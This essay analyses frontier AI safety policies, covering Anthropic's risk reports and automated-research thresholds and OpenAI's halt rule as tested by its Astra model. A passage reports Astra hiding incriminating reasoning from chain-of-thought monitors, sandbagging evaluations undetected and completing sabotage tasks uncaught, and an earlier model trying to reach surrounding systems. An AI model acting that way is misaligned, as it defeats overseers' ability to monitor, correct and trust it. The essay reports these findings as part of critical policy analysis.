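The policy also introduced regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic has to describe its threat models, the evidence about its models' abilities and behaviour, and how well its safeguards work. It then assesses the risk that remains from each threat and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If its models pose a significant risk, it must say so even when competitors' models make its own contribution small. It also has to disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous report, so readers can compare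 the two.

This format suits a poorly understood threat better than a threshold does, because a company can discuss conflicting evidence without declaring a pass or a fail. But it only helps if the company includes the threat in the report. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned systems, and automated research. They don't cover persuasion, so Anthropic could leave it out of every report without breaking its policy.

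The word "strong" is also undefined. Anthropic acknowledges that one company's view of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether the arguments are adequate. Until they do, a developer can call its own argument strong, and critics have no agreed standard for disputing it.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on GovAI's blog, Williams and Freund give their personal views, which started out rather negative and became more positive. Their main worry was the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have credibly signaled serious danger, and publishing a report that the risk is too high while defending the release won't cause the same alarm. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their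 own promises.

Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. The old policy let the company lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. They prefer honesty about such limits to a promise that a company won't keep, and they point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They value the Risk Reports partly because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use. But they warn that Anthropic will in effect judge its own progress, since it still sets its own goals, decides what to redact, and must get outside review only in narrow circumstances.

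### Numbers for automated research

Anthropic has tried to put figures on the threat of AI dramatically speeding up AI research, which could easily have stayed vague. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if AI progress could accelerate to double its previous rate for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automated research.

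Suppose a company employs 500 researchers at a total cost of $500 million a year. The limit for the first condition would be five times that, or $2.5 billion. A model that could do all their work for $2 billion would meet the condition, even though the people would be cheaper. A model that needed $3 billion would not, but if running costs halved every year, it would fall below the limit in just over three months. The factor of five therefore gives the developer a little warning before a model becomes as cheap as the researchers.

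The word "fully" is harder to apply. A model that could do 95% of the work would not meet the first condition, although a company with such a model and 25 remaining researchers might move much faster than before. A company also can't easily test full replacement without taking its researchers off the work. It would have to test the model on a sample of their projects instead, and critics could object that the sample left out the hardest parts of the job.

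The second condition is meant to catch acceleration however it comes about. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' progress in one year. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate has a factor of 81, not 18. More generally:

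rate compared with normal = ln(observed yearly factor) / ln(normal yearly factor)

A year with a factor of 27 would be 1.5 times the normal rate and would not qualify.

The result depends heavily on what counts as normal. If researchers observe a factor of 81 and believe the normal factor is 6, progress is 2.45 times its usual rate and the model is over the threshold. If they believe the normal factor is 12, progress is only 1.77 times its usual rate and the model is under the threshold. Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the research, that comparison relies on increasingly old data or on guesses about what people would have achieved alone. The policy also refers to progress in "aggregate capabilities" without defining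 a scale for them.

Anthropic then has to judge why progress has accelerated, because new staff or more computing power could double the rate without automation. The policy is fairly cautious here, since automation only has to be a plausible cause of much of the increase. But the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, which Anthropic has to forecast.

The wording has already changed since version 3.0, which used a fixed comparison of two years of 2018–2024 progress compressed into one. Before that, according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also had a lower threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and it had promised to make an affirmative case for safety when a model reached that threshold. Version 3.4 has no lower threshold, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier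 to measure.

OpenAI's threshold for the same danger shows a problem with measuring progress only after it happens. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 (for example, four weeks) and sustains that pace for several months. thezvi points out that confirming the second condition would take at least three generations, and probably more, because each new model could speed up work on the next. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

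Even with these weaknesses, Anthropic's definition lets critics check and improve it in ways that "dramatic acceleration" alone would not. They can ask for the estimate of normal progress, recalculate the ratio, or propose a test that is easier to run for whether a model can replace researchers.

### Temporary safeguards and early warnings

A developer that isn't yet sure whether a model is dangerous can adopt interim safeguards when the model reaches an early-warning level, and set a date for reviewing them. OpenAI did much of this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, when it could not yet rule out Critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI restricted the model's network and tool access, strengthened the protection of its weights, and extended monitoring to all uses in which Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI confirmed the Critical level 25 days later, and Astra would have spent those days under weaker controls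 if the company had waited for confirmation.

The right warning level depends on how quickly the ability grows and how long the safeguards take to build. Suppose the score on some test doubles every *d* months, the developer tests every *i* months, and new safeguards take *s* months. If *T* is the dangerous score, the warning level should be no higher than:

*T* / 2^((*i* + *s*)/*d*)

If the ability doubles every four months, the developer tests for it every two months, and the safeguards take six months to build, the warning level is a quarter of *T*. If the ability doubles every two months instead, the level falls to a sixteenth of *T*. A developer that can't build safeguards quickly must therefore react to much weaker signs of danger, or be ready to pause when the warning comes.

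For a threat like superhuman persuasion, nobody knows *T*. The developer can still choose a result that would be surprising enough to justify caution, as in this invented rule:

| Part of the rule | Wording |
|---|---|
| Warning level | In ten-minute conversations, the model changes more minds than any of 20 professional campaigners |
| Interim safeguards | No access for political campaigns; release to at most 100,000 users; records that approved researchers can study |
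| Review date | Six months after the model reaches the warning level |
| Work to finish by then | A definition of the harm, drafted with people from outside the company |
| If the work isn't finished | The safeguards stay in place, and the company publishes its reasons for the delay |

The warning level commits the company to particular consequences if testers observe a given result, even though superhuman persuasion remains undefined. A model could reach that level without being dangerous.

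Critics can fairly call the figures arbitrary and ask why the number of campaigners is 20 and not 200. Interim safeguards also burden people who have done nothing wrong. When OpenAI limited access to Astra's most powerful cyber abilities, it acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that its checks might interrupt tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. If the threat is vague, a company could impose restrictions like these for years without learning whether they had prevented anything.

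A review date helps only if the safeguards stay in place by default. If they lapse unless someone renews them, a company that wants to be rid of them can leave the definition unfinished. Keeping them until the company finishes the work gives it a commercial reason to pay for the research. A bad safeguard could then survive because the research turns out to be very hard, so the company should be able to replace it with a less costly one that protects people at least as well.

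### Halting until safeguards exist

OpenAI's 2025 framework is stricter about the most dangerous models. In all three Tracked Categories, OpenAI must "halt further development" of models at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. A halt prevents a company from building something it doesn't know how to control and gives it a strong reason to work out the safeguards early. Outsiders can also understand the promise more easily than a page of conditions.

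The main objection, which Anthropic raises, is that a company that stops alone may let less careful competitors take the lead. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it has, or will imminently have, a model that crosses its automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

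A halt also needs a trigger. Nobody can show that a model has reached an undefined level of superhuman persuasion, so a rule that requires such proof would never apply. A company could instead halt whenever it can't rule the threat out, but it might never be able to resume, because no test could rule out something undefined.

Astra was the first real trial of OpenAI's rule, and this is how it went:

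| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face breach; its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had paused |
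| 1 September | Placed Astra at the Critical level, and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI slowed down but never completely stopped developing Astra. Whether it followed its own rule depends on how one reads the text. Read literally, the rule requires a halt once a model is at the Critical level. By the day OpenAI concluded that Astra was at that level, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough, so the halt began and ended on the same day. A stricter reader could answer that Astra already had the dangerous abilities before 1 September, while OpenAI was measuring them, and that some training continued throughout.

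Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the 2025 framework doesn't define a Critical standard. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August, two weeks before the designation, it announced that it would revise the framework, but it released Astra under the old one.

OpenAI did publish evidence about the safeguards. On a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach surrounding systems in 56% of cases without its production safeguards, while Astra never tried. These are large improvements, but OpenAI's announcement did not say what refusal rate would have been too low. Readers can therefore tell that Astra was better than its predecessor, but not whether it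 was good enough for the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), however, reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught.

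OpenAI created its research category for undermining safeguards to cover threats it cannot yet measure. For a model at High or Critical, the case for the safeguards has to hold up even if the model can undermine them. OpenAI responded that the findings about Astra came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in other tests. That is a reason to expect fewer attempts, but it doesn't make the monitor any better at catching one. The case therefore relies more on the model's good behaviour than it would if the model couldn't hide its reasoning.

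OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework by early December. On 28 September, it said it was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs. Its November account of its safeguards is not a new version of the Preparedness Framework. Under the old threshold, OpenAI still had to compare Astra with a definition it had published more than a year earlier, announce an unwelcome result and delay part of its work. Its rules could not have forced a similar announcement about persuasion, because it had removed persuasion from the framework.

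### When the company writes its own definition

All four answers leave the developer with a conflict of interest. Its definition of the threat determines how soon expensive safeguards become necessary, so a company that wants to release a model gains from a lenient definition. If the evidence supports two readings and one would cost the company two months of sales, even people acting in good faith will probably find the other more convincing.

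The measurability criterion creates a similar but less obvious problem. A company that doesn't invest in a test for a threat can truthfully say that the threat isn't measurable, and so doesn't have to set a binding threshold for it. OpenAI's commitment to research its Research Categories reduces the temptation to avoid testing, but OpenAI decides how much to spend and whether the results are good enough.

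Senior managers also have the final say. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, and the company's leadership can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Outsiders can find it hard to check even how this work is staffed. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times said OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

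Heavy consequences can make the problem worse. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic changed its policy partly because reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Under the new policy, a declaration has less severe consequences, which may make the company more honest, but it also achieves less. Astra is some evidence that a company will declare an inconvenient result even under a strict rule. That evidence is limited, because OpenAI was able to release the model two days later and because a Critical rating is also publicity for the product's capabilities.

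Competition can loosen safeguards too. OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the other developer. Suppose one company's safeguards take 100 hours to defeat and a second company's take 60. If a third releases a similar model whose safeguards take 20 hours, the second could drop to 25 and the first to 30. Each would still be stricter than the company below it, but overall protection would have fallen sharply. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

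SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, looked for such gaps by scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The total scores, published in late 2025, ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had no numerical limit on the risk they would accept and no clear level of capability at which they would pause development. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%, since on many criteria no company had a good practice to copy. This suggests that copying one another won't be enough. The study came before Anthropic's new policy, and it assessed how well the frameworks were constructed, not whether their safeguards work.

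Shared standards could leave each company less free to choose a convenient definition. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offer a starting point for such standards and propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But companies that draft a standard together still share an interest in making it lenient, so people who don't profit from the models would need real influence over the wording.

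A developer can also limit the problem on its own. It can publish its definition before testing begins and have outsiders try to name a dangerous model that the definition would miss. When it changes a threshold, it can report for the next year how each model scores under both the old and new versions. If a model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, everyone can see that, and the developer has to explain why the old threshold was wrong.
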